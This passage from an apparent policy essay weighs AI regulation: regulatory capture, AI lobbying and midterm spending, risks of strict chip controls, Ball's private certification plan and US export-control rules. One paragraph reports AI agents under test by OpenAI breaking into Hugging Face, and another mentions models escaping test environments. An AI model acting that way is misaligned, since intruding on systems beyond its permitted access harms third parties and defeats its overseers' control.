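A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes it harder to treat the two decisions as separate. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*), and it later labeled the company a supply chain risk. In August, a judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Four weeks later, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). That court found "ample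 support" for the label, though one judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If the California judge was right, a government department punished a company for restricting what the military could do with its models. Anthropic could survive losing those contracts, but it could hardly train a leading model if the same government also cut off its chips.

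Rivalry between states can weaken civilian rules as well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they believe that every month gained in AI development does more for national security than oversight could. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law.

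Abiri thinks the belief is mistaken, partly because a lead in AI doesn't last, and that national security calls for stronger regulation. Abiri and Tabarrok describe much the same incentive but draw opposite conclusions from it. Abiri has the better argument about what governments should do. But Abiri also says the belief persists because it suits companies and politicians. If so, showing that it is false may not change what governments do. These replies don't refute the military premise, but it doesn't follow from that premise that leaving companies unregulated would make military AI any safer.

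### Why small groups win

Tabarrok's premise about organised groups rests on the economist Mancur Olson's argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

Suppose a proposed rule would cost one firm $1 billion and give 100 million people $20 each, leaving the country $1 billion better off. Suppose also that every $10 million of lobbying, for or against, moves the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. If the firm spends $10 million, it saves $100 million on average. The public could cancel this out if everybody gave ten cents, and each person would get back $2 on average. But one person's ten cents moves the chance by only one in a billion, which is worth two millionths of a cent to that person. Each person does better by keeping the ten cents, whatever the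 others do, so only the firm lobbies.

Higher stakes make little difference. If the rule reduced each person's risk of dying and was worth $10,000 to them, a ten-cent gift would still return only a thousandth of a cent to the giver. But for people who care about everybody's gain and not only their own, ten cents buys an expected $2 of public benefit, a return of twenty to one compared with the firm's ten to one. A fairly small number of such people can therefore make a campaign group worth funding. Mjreard, who also replied to Tabarrok, describes AI safety advocates in roughly these terms, as an organised group of experts who compete with more selfish interests for influence.

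George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in 1971. In the classic model of regulatory capture that grew out of his work, established companies may welcome strict rules, because an expensive licence keeps new competitors out. Researchers now also use the term for cases where companies get weak rules or lax enforcement. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture, because the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. With AI chips, capture could mean a licence so demanding that only companies the size of Google could obtain one, or a compute threshold so high that it covers almost no one.

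Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that large technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Ball worries more about the many other groups a central AI regulator would attract, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies whose incomes AI threatens. These groups might well get strict rules, but a regulator busy protecting them from competition would have less time to prevent catastrophes.

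### What researchers have found about AI companies' influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei asked what the companies wanted from policymakers, showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy, and asked which ones mattered most for AI. Two colleagues then coded the transcripts independently. The study counts industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest, which excludes both failed lobbying and lobbying that produces a sensible rule.

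Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss and how they think about them, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. One example is telling officials that any regulation would hand victory to China. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and companies withholding or selecting information in 9. Only four experts singled out donations and gifts as important at that time.

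Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which is what the classic theory predicts, and one of those three thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. An expert at a European think tank described companies trying to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that the law would count fewer models as advanced. This example counts against simple hardware rules, because a single number gives lobbyists an obvious target.

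Most of those interviewed did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their study as evidence that it had. Their sample was small and not random, and they looked only for harmful influence. The study is good evidence of what well-informed people feared in early 2024, before much regulation existed, but not of how often companies got what they wanted.

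*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies bury officials in technical material, as some suspect. It examines the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

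That fits the earlier interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. But it doesn't show what happens in private meetings, and a company that withholds its most important information would also cite little evidence in public.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion. It identifies 249 cases that fit one of 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the avoidance or disputed interpretation of existing laws. Many of these cases might not count under Wei's definition, because a company can repeat a slogan without changing any policy. The study is therefore more useful for identifying the methods companies use than for measuring how well they work.

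Lobbying on AI has grown very quickly. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 total was 26% of all federal lobbyists, and companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring. Tanglis and O'Grady say this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their figures can't show what Congress would have done without it. Their count also includes anyone who reported working on AI even once. Many of the clients came from health care, media, finance and defence, which supports Ball's point about the range of interests involved. The chip maker Nvidia was one of six companies that together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

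The 2026 midterm elections showed some of the limits of what concentrated money can achieve. Super PACs focused on AI, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Stan reports. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million in South Carolina, supporting a candidate who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In a New York primary, it spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to another candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

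White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that, for both industries, most of the money spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, apparently because the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

In the worked example, only one firm had a reason to lobby, but in the real elections both sides had organised money and voters were paying attention. Both are unlikely when officials decide how to count a chip's operations or which customers need a licence, so companies that lose elections may still get favourable detailed rules. Tabarrok's premise about organised groups is the best supported of the four, though the industry is less united than the premise implies.

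### When a good law turns bad

Tabarrok anticipates the reply that advocates could change governments' incentives. He thinks AI safety advocates could at most hope to match the success of the 1970s environmental movement. That movement won laws that restrained the federal government, including the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Yet Tabarrok says that NEPA now obstructs clean energy. By his account, it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail, and its paperwork hurts a clean-energy start-up much more than it hurts Shell. He concludes that even when a movement gets the law it asked for, ordinary political incentives can turn that law to other uses.

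The commenter tlevin objected that Tabarrok had shown only that governments regulate AI badly *by default*, which doesn't mean that campaigning for a particular rule is harmful. Some regulations backfire, but tlevin counts the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and CFCs (which damage the ozone layer) as successes. To predict failure for AI, Tabarrok would have to show that NEPA is a better comparison than these successes, or that failures like it are more common. Tabarrok replied that campaigning for a specific rule is risky too, because any campaign that makes people afraid of AI also helps those who want quite different rules.

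A cap on computing power is more like the leaded petrol ban, which removed a substance that inspectors can measure. A licence that depends on a written safety assessment is more like NEPA, which requires a procedure and lets anyone go ahead who can pay for the procedure or get an exemption. The petrol ban succeeded, but it took decades, since leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in the 1920s and the final ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Refiners could also sell unleaded petrol instead, whereas a company that has to stop a large training run may have no substitute to sell.

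Mjreard objected that Tabarrok judges whole areas of policy when he should ask what each campaign adds. Germany's energy policy may have been bad overall, but its investment in solar research in the early 2000s did a great deal of good, and people could support that investment without supporting restrictions on nuclear power. Mjreard argued that governments will regulate AI anyway, so the realistic question is whether their bad policies will include some good ideas. Tabarrok conceded that this was fair but repeated his warning about fear. His concession turns his argument from a case against all AI regulation into a case for being careful about which rules to support.

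### Four ways regulation could raise the risk

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tells four short fictional stories about how heavy regulation might cause this harm. The stories are meant as archetypes more than predictions, and some contradict each other. Still, 1a3orn strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes.

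In the first story, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to fix a slight decline in its recognition of faces with tattoos or piercings instead, because the agency won't approve the model until she does. Congress passed the rules before anyone had invented the techniques that worry her. Complying with the law therefore takes up the time of people who might have found the danger. This problem seems likely wherever a law lists specific tests, and much less likely under a simple cap on computing power.

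In the second story, a small group applies for computing power to study how models work inside. The agency refuses, while approving huge requests from the leading AI companies and from defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. This can happen without corruption, because the application form suits the organisations that officials already know and see as national assets. One character says that people shouldn't expect the agency to pursue the goal it was founded for, because it has procedures rather than goals. This is a serious problem for the proposal, mentioned by Sastry and colleagues, that governments could direct more chips to safety researchers.

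1a3orn imagines that a hit film about an AI catastrophe frightens the United States into banning anyone from connecting more than a handful of H100 chips. American laboratories close, and their researchers move to countries such as India and Australia. Within one to four years AI is as dangerous as before, but the work now happens in countries where safety is a lower priority. The scenario doesn't account for the researchers' continued need for chips, when the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain. It will become more plausible as China makes more of its own chips.

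In the last story, a law forbids anyone to train models above a certain amount of computation without a licence. The law ends open-source AI and forces everyone to buy from the largest companies, three of which come to produce more than half of all American manufactured goods. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared the opposite, that companies would weaken the rules. But a threshold could concentrate power even if no company had lobbied for it, because only the largest companies could afford to comply. A higher threshold would spare small developers, but it would also let more training go ahead unchecked.

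### Whether the alternative is worse

Two years before Plan A, Kokotajlo complained on LessWrong that Tabarrok had not engaged with the main argument for regulation. Supporters of regulation know that it often goes wrong, but they want to try it because they think the world is in even more danger without it. Kokotajlo compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise.

Richard Ngo replied that he had seen little writing from these supporters on how capture might make AI more dangerous. He distrusted the whole form of argument, and said the regulation the most worried people want could itself cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. He added that people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80%.

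Suppose, for illustration, that strict regulation would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but add a ten-point risk of tyranny or a bungled government project. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe without regulation at 80% would expect regulation to lower the total risk to about 50%, and should support it. Someone who puts it at 10% would expect the total to rise to about 15%, and should oppose it. They disagree about regulation even though they agree about how well governments behave. The break-even point is a starting risk of 20%, so Tabarrok's claims about incentives can't settle whether to regulate without an estimate of the danger from unregulated AI.

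The danger of tyranny counts both for and against regulation. A commenter, Rudi C, argued that a pause would be selective, with governments and other central powers carrying on in secret, and that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Wei Dai answered that he arguably had, and that his parents certainly had. He thinks advanced AI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and he supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent that. Their disagreement depends largely on whether a pause would bind the state, and Rudi C's fear is reasonable if it wouldn't.

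Kokotajlo shared more of this worry than his first reply showed. He recalled telling Ngo that regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, and that it had made him question whether their work was helping. He thought the rules then under discussion, which relied on testing models and fixing the problems found, could easily end up exempting the big companies that most needed to stop. He left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this. He liked the idea of a plain pause because it would be harder to corrupt, but he thought the companies were too powerful for it to happen.

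His minimal proposal would require companies to publish what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems will behave as intended. Everyone else could read this information even if an official captured by the companies ignored it.

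## The case for giving the state only limited control

Others besides Kokotajlo are looking for a government role that does not require great wisdom or restraint. David Schneider-Joseph accepts light rules on chips but fears strict ones. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock want governments to prepare for heavy regulation without imposing it yet. Dean Ball wants governments to license private bodies that would do most of the regulating.

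### Why stricter control could be more dangerous

Schneider-Joseph, who blogs as thedavidsj, played a leading part in advising the US government on its AI chip export controls. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, he objects to the common argument that a short delay in enjoying AI's benefits is obviously worth accepting to avoid a large risk of catastrophe. He says this argument leaves out any danger from the mechanism used to slow AI down.

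A strict chip regime would give great power to whoever ran it, partly because the controls would have to be severe and so much depends on computing. Schneider-Joseph thinks this is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening, since a leader could use the regime to stay in power permanently. He thinks the result could include so much suffering and so little liberty that it would be worse than no future.

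He considers some export controls and know-your-customer rules for chips justifiable, but claims that the danger grows as the rules get stricter. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% without chip rules, 15% with light rules and 10% with strict ones. Suppose also that light rules add a one-point risk of permanent tyranny, and strict rules add eight points. The total risk is then 20% with no rules, about 16% with light ones and about 18% with strict ones. Somebody who believed these numbers should choose light rules, even though strict rules would be better than none.

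Those numbers are invented, and Schneider-Joseph offers none of his own. He says only that the risks from draconian measures are probably significantly greater than the risks they would prevent. This is the main difficulty with his view, because many possible policies fall between checking customers' identities and controlling the world's whole supply of computing power, and he doesn't say at what point the risks of control begin to exceed the risks it prevents.

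### The comparison with uranium

People who think strict chip controls would not be unusual often point to uranium. Sastry and colleagues develop the comparison in an appendix. Processing plants enrich mined uranium into fuel for a power station or, with more enrichment, material for a bomb. Similarly, developers use manufactured chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. Governments have tracked nuclear material for decades with inspections, serial numbers and remote monitoring, and there has never been a case of nuclear terrorism. Chips may even be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their production depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

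Schneider-Joseph answers that uranium in bulk has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. A government can make sure that uranium goes only to power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. But AI chips are a general-purpose technology, so officials can't control how the chips are used without looking at what their users do. He spent months searching for a technical way to block only the excessively risky uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

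Sastry and colleagues concede several weaknesses in the comparison between AI and nuclear regulation. Enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable AI model, and chips are harder to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive. Published bomb designs are of little use to someone without the material, but published model weights let a moderately skilled person skip the expensive training. Governments also built the nuclear rules over decades, mostly in response to crises, and North Korea got around them.

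The comparison is most useful as evidence that governments can track a scarce physical input for a long time. Schneider-Joseph's objection is about monitoring how people use that input. It has little force against a chip registry or an inspector who counts chips, because neither reveals anything about people's conversations with a chatbot. It is much stronger against rules that require officials to know what each chip is computing.

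### Keeping chip rules narrow

Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring computation could expose people's private lives, and that remote off-switches would give attackers a target. They write that control over computation is now fairly widely distributed, and that centralised power has often helped rulers to suppress dissent and entrench inequality, and has led to poor economic decisions.

Their main advice is to keep the rules narrow by exempting ordinary consumer hardware and non-AI chips. That would leave very little to regulate. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. President Biden's 2023 order was similarly narrow. It called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would have cost at least $100 million at the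 time.

Supporters of limited state control would reserve preventive controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and leave the rest to fines and lawsuits. Regulators should review their thresholds at least once a year. The law should limit what information officials can demand and from whom, and people should be able to challenge decisions in court. Inspectors general, whistleblower protections and public reports would help outsiders notice abuses.

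These safeguards address much of Schneider-Joseph's worry in a country whose courts still work. His greatest fear is a leader who ignores judges, and the safeguards help least there because such a leader can also ignore an inspector general.

Narrow rules may also be hard to keep narrow. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs fewer chips, so a government has to extend the rules to smaller machines or accept that they will cover fewer dangerous models. Sastry and colleagues choose to accept less coverage, and advise society to build defences in the meantime against AI that runs on unregulated hardware. The United States expanded its export controls instead. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball recalls that these began in 2022 as a "small yard, high fence" around a few products for China. Within about two years, the Biden administration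 had written rules for large clusters of chips and the most advanced models worldwide. This is only one case, and officials were trying to stop chips from reaching China rather than to make AI safe, but it supports the suspicion that chip controls tend to grow.

### Whether an unregulated race would spread power

Scott Alexander, defending Plan A on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that critics compare its dangers with an imaginary alternative in which nobody gains too much power. If AI doesn't take over by itself, he expects the current race to end with one company winning. That company might dominate AI as Google dominates search, but its market would be most of the work people are now paid to do. Its government would then want a share of that power, or might seize the company outright, and ordinary people would have little say in either case.

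Plan A expects its shared ceiling and publication rules to prevent this. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

Alexander also points out that companies already monitor people a good deal. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Plan A would bar consumer AI services from keeping any data about their users, so in this respect it would give people more privacy than they have now.

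Alexander is right that leaving companies alone also risks tyranny, a danger Schneider-Joseph doesn't weigh in his short essay. But Alexander is defending the whole of Plan A, and he concedes that a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish research, which spreads it. The leaders Schneider-Joseph worries about are the most likely to do this.

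A legislature could put the ban and the publication duty in one law, so that the ban lapses if anybody repeals the duty. That would make it harder for a later government to keep only the ban, but it would not protect against a government that left out the duty from the start. Alexander's reply therefore weakens the case for leaving AI unregulated more than the case for keeping control limited. Customer checks and a chip registry do little to stop one company from winning the race, but they give a bad government much less to misuse.

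### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should start building a competent agency now, since doing so takes years, but hold back heavy rules until the need is clear. This approach is meant to avoid choosing between weak and strong regulation too early. The paper assumes that AI as significant as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what risks and benefits it will bring, and that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.

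The programme for limited state control is mostly about information and people. AI companies would report safety-test results and security measures to a federal agency, and publish whatever isn't sensitive. Once those duties were working, independent auditors would check whether companies' safety plans were adequate and whether the companies followed them. Employees could report serious dangers to the government without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken a law. The government would test models itself and write voluntary standards for protecting them from theft. It would also hire more experts than it currently needs, and might keep a "reserve corps" of people in industry to call on in an emergency.

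The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The "radical" part is the budget, because they want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they think a 5% chance of success would easily justify the money, given what is at stake.

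They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. An agency could have changed the definition fairly quickly, but California would have needed a new law. Compute thresholds have the same problem, so this advice would be useful for hardware rules too.

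A strong objection is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that better information and better staff are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agency. They leave out broader emergency powers because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic persuaded them that powers that could be used to stop a dangerous model can also be used to punish a company for its legal position in a contract negotiation.

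With that restraint, the government might recognise a danger in time but have no quick legal way to act. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023 and that institutions tend to respond too late to exponential change, as many did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. This is a problem for a plan that waits until the need for regulation is clear. Their best answer is the "if-then" rule, which a legislature passes in advance and which takes effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in a test. This would save time in an emergency, but somebody would still have to choose a reliable test before knowing what the danger will look like.

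### Whether an agency without duties keeps its skills

Experts may not want to stay at an agency that can study a problem but can't act on it. If a fifth of those remaining left each year and weren't replaced, only about a third would be left after five years. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that hiring is already difficult because private companies sometimes pay many times a government salary.

The US agency that tests AI models is a discouraging example. It began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Staff have left, and the agency has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the agency's staff to report to it informally.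 Critics fear this will let politicians soften the agency's findings, although others hope it will bring more attention and money.

Its leadership has been just as unstable. The agency hired a director in April 2026 who left within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. By November there was still no permanent director. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian article *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that officials pushed out the director hired in April because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. If that is true, an expert lost his job for having the experience at a leading AI company that Winter and Bullock want governments to recruit.

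The agency's expertise can improve decisions only if the people making them ask for it, and the government doesn't seem to have relied much on the agency when it did act. In June, the Commerce Department temporarily banned Anthropic's models through an export-control directive, and Syzov notes that the testing agency did not play a central role. In July, the White House also left the agency off the list of participants in a new AI security programme.

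This isn't quite a fair test of *Radical Optionality*, because Winter and Bullock want Congress to write the agency into law, give it a wider role and fund it properly, and Congress has done none of that. They call the British institute world-leading and say that one of its official goals, under two prime ministers from different parties, has been to hire researchers from leading laboratories. Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can attract skilled people without the power to punish companies, as long as governments keep supporting it. A legal duty to receive and assess companies' reports would probably help, since it would give staff regular work and make the agency harder to sideline. Still, the proposal depends on politicians funding an agency before a crisis, and American politicians have so far provided very little money.

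### How private certification would work

Ball's framework would give most of this work to private organisations. A government commission would license several of them after checking that they had the necessary skills and were independent of the AI industry. Each would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these certifiers and submit to an annual audit. In return, victims could no longer sue the developer for harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

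Ball compares AI with the telephone network and the electricity supply. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks it would be unreasonable to make a developer pay for everything people do with AI. The protection from liability would not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if one of its models escaped from its test environment and harmed someone. Ball also suggests that lawmakers could weaken or remove the protection for the worst harms, such as those causing more than $500 million in damage.

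Winter and Bullock regard the threat of lawsuits as one of the main reasons companies avoid causing widespread harm. If certification protected companies from lawsuits over catastrophes, they would have less reason to prevent them, and safety would depend more on the certifier's standards.

Ball prefers several certifiers to one government regulator because certifiers could hire faster, adopt new technology sooner and try different methods. He also rejects chip controls as the main way to govern American developers. He writes that a chip that reports on its own computations would be at least a government-mandated security weakness, and at worst a tool for watching everyone's use of AI. He does support faster permits for data centres that meet strict security requirements.

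Winter and Bullock point out that the plan still needs a competent state, because somebody has to decide which certifiers deserve a licence. Ball suggests giving a seat on the commission to the director of the AI Safety Institute or of its parent body. By November 2026, the head of the parent body was also serving as the institute's director.

### Whether certifiers would compete by being lenient

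Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong when companies choose who will judge them. These agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The bond's issuer usually pays for the rating, so it can choose the agency that offers the best grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest rating to huge numbers of bonds backed by risky home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

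An AI certifier would face similar pressure. Ball thinks private donors would be willing to fund certifiers, which could free certifiers from depending on developers' fees, but they would still need clients to have any influence. His main safeguard is collective punishment. If a certifier is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients then lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A developer therefore has a reason to avoid a lenient certifier whose other clients might cause a disaster.

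Suppose that choosing the lenient certifier saves a developer $400 million a year in testing and delays, and that losing legal protection would cost it $5 billion. The lenient certifier is worth choosing unless the chance that its licence is revoked exceeds 8% a year. If each client has a 2% chance of causing a major harm each year, and the commission always responds by revoking the certifier's licence, the chance of revocation is 7.8% with four clients and 9.6% with five, so the fifth developer would stay away. But if the commission revoked the licence only half the time, eight developers could join before the risk became too high, and that may be all the leading American ones.

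The commission might well hesitate, because revocation would hurt many companies at once, perhaps including some that hospitals and the armed forces rely on. The more clients a lenient certifier had, the harder it would be to close. The US financial regulator has been able to revoke a rating agency's registration since 2006, but the three largest agencies are all still in business. In 2015, one of its tougher penalties barred Standard & Poor's from rating one kind of commercial mortgage bond for a year. Developers would also fear revocation less if they could quickly move to another certifier.

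Supporters of private audits prefer the example of accountants. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the AI transparency campaign group Transparency Coalition, cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came out. The case shows that a bad audit can destroy an auditor, but that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts, and investors had lost their money by the time the firm collapsed.

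California has begun to build a system of this kind. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and another on a state register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his framework, sponsored the first law, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. The register doesn't have to exist until January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the audits assess the internal controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law. A company with a dangerous model could therefore pass such an audit if the law didn't prohibit the danger.

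Paying for independent checks is already a problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI computation used in the investigation. An evaluator that needs a company's money to investigate that company can't count on getting it next time, though the payment doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

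Ball's certification is also voluntary, because he wants it to compete with ordinary liability law. The companies with the worst safety practices may be the least interested in joining. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 instead requires the developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. A reckless company can't opt out of the audit, although it may still look for a lenient auditor.

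## What chip rules have been written to achieve

Since October 2022, the United States has used licences to decide which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips. These rules are better evidence of what officials want than theories about their incentives, because officials had to state each rule's purpose and specify what sellers and buyers must do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the rules. Its press releases, such as *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), state its mission as "advancing U.S. national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives". It is supposed to do this by running export controls and treaty compliance, and by promoting American leadership in technology. The mission doesn't explicitly include preventing harm from AI, although some of that work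 can count as national security. It also comes close to a dual mandate, in which one agency must both promote an industry and police it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited legal power to act on safety. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so an American company can install chips in a Texas data centre and train any model there without a BIS licence. The Commerce Department used export-control powers against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but that order applied to one company's products, and no chip rule required it.

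### Keeping chips from the Chinese military

The controls of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to a BIS press release, both rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

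The rules identify an advanced chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the October 2023 rule, exporters needed a licence to sell such a chip to China, and BIS's default was to refuse. Neither rule requires anyone to test an AI model or limits how a developer may release one.

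In October 2024, BIS created a faster route for foreign data centres that it had approved in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS details of their customers and security measures, and that the host country would have to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure". The phrase seems to mean safe from theft and diversion, so a data centre could meet that standard while training an untested model.

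### A control on model weights that nobody enforced

In its last days, the Biden administration came closest to regulating models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the control applied to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

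The US export controls on advanced chips were meant to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while making it available to countries and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that approved data centres would also have had to meet baseline security requirements from January 2026.

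This would have helped safety somewhat, since stolen weights can be dangerous whoever trained them. But the rule governed where a model could go and how its owner stored it, whether or not the model was dangerous. A developer who wanted to send a private model to a data centre abroad might have needed a licence, while one who published a similar model for anyone to download would not. BIS may have had little choice about exempting published models, because US export law has long exempted published information.

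BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and US partners and allies. The rule nonetheless remained published for the next 18 months. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the required notices to Congress about its decision.

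When BIS dropped the rule, it warned foreign companies about training dangerous models for Chinese firms. A company could end up on a US blacklist if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the company had broken no export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. So BIS considered what a model could do, but only when the customer came from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

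### What exporters must promise before selling to China

In January 2026, BIS loosened the controls with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips sold to China and Macau with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X is only just within the limits. BIS said it aimed to maintain American "technological superiority" and secure the national security benefits of leading in AI.

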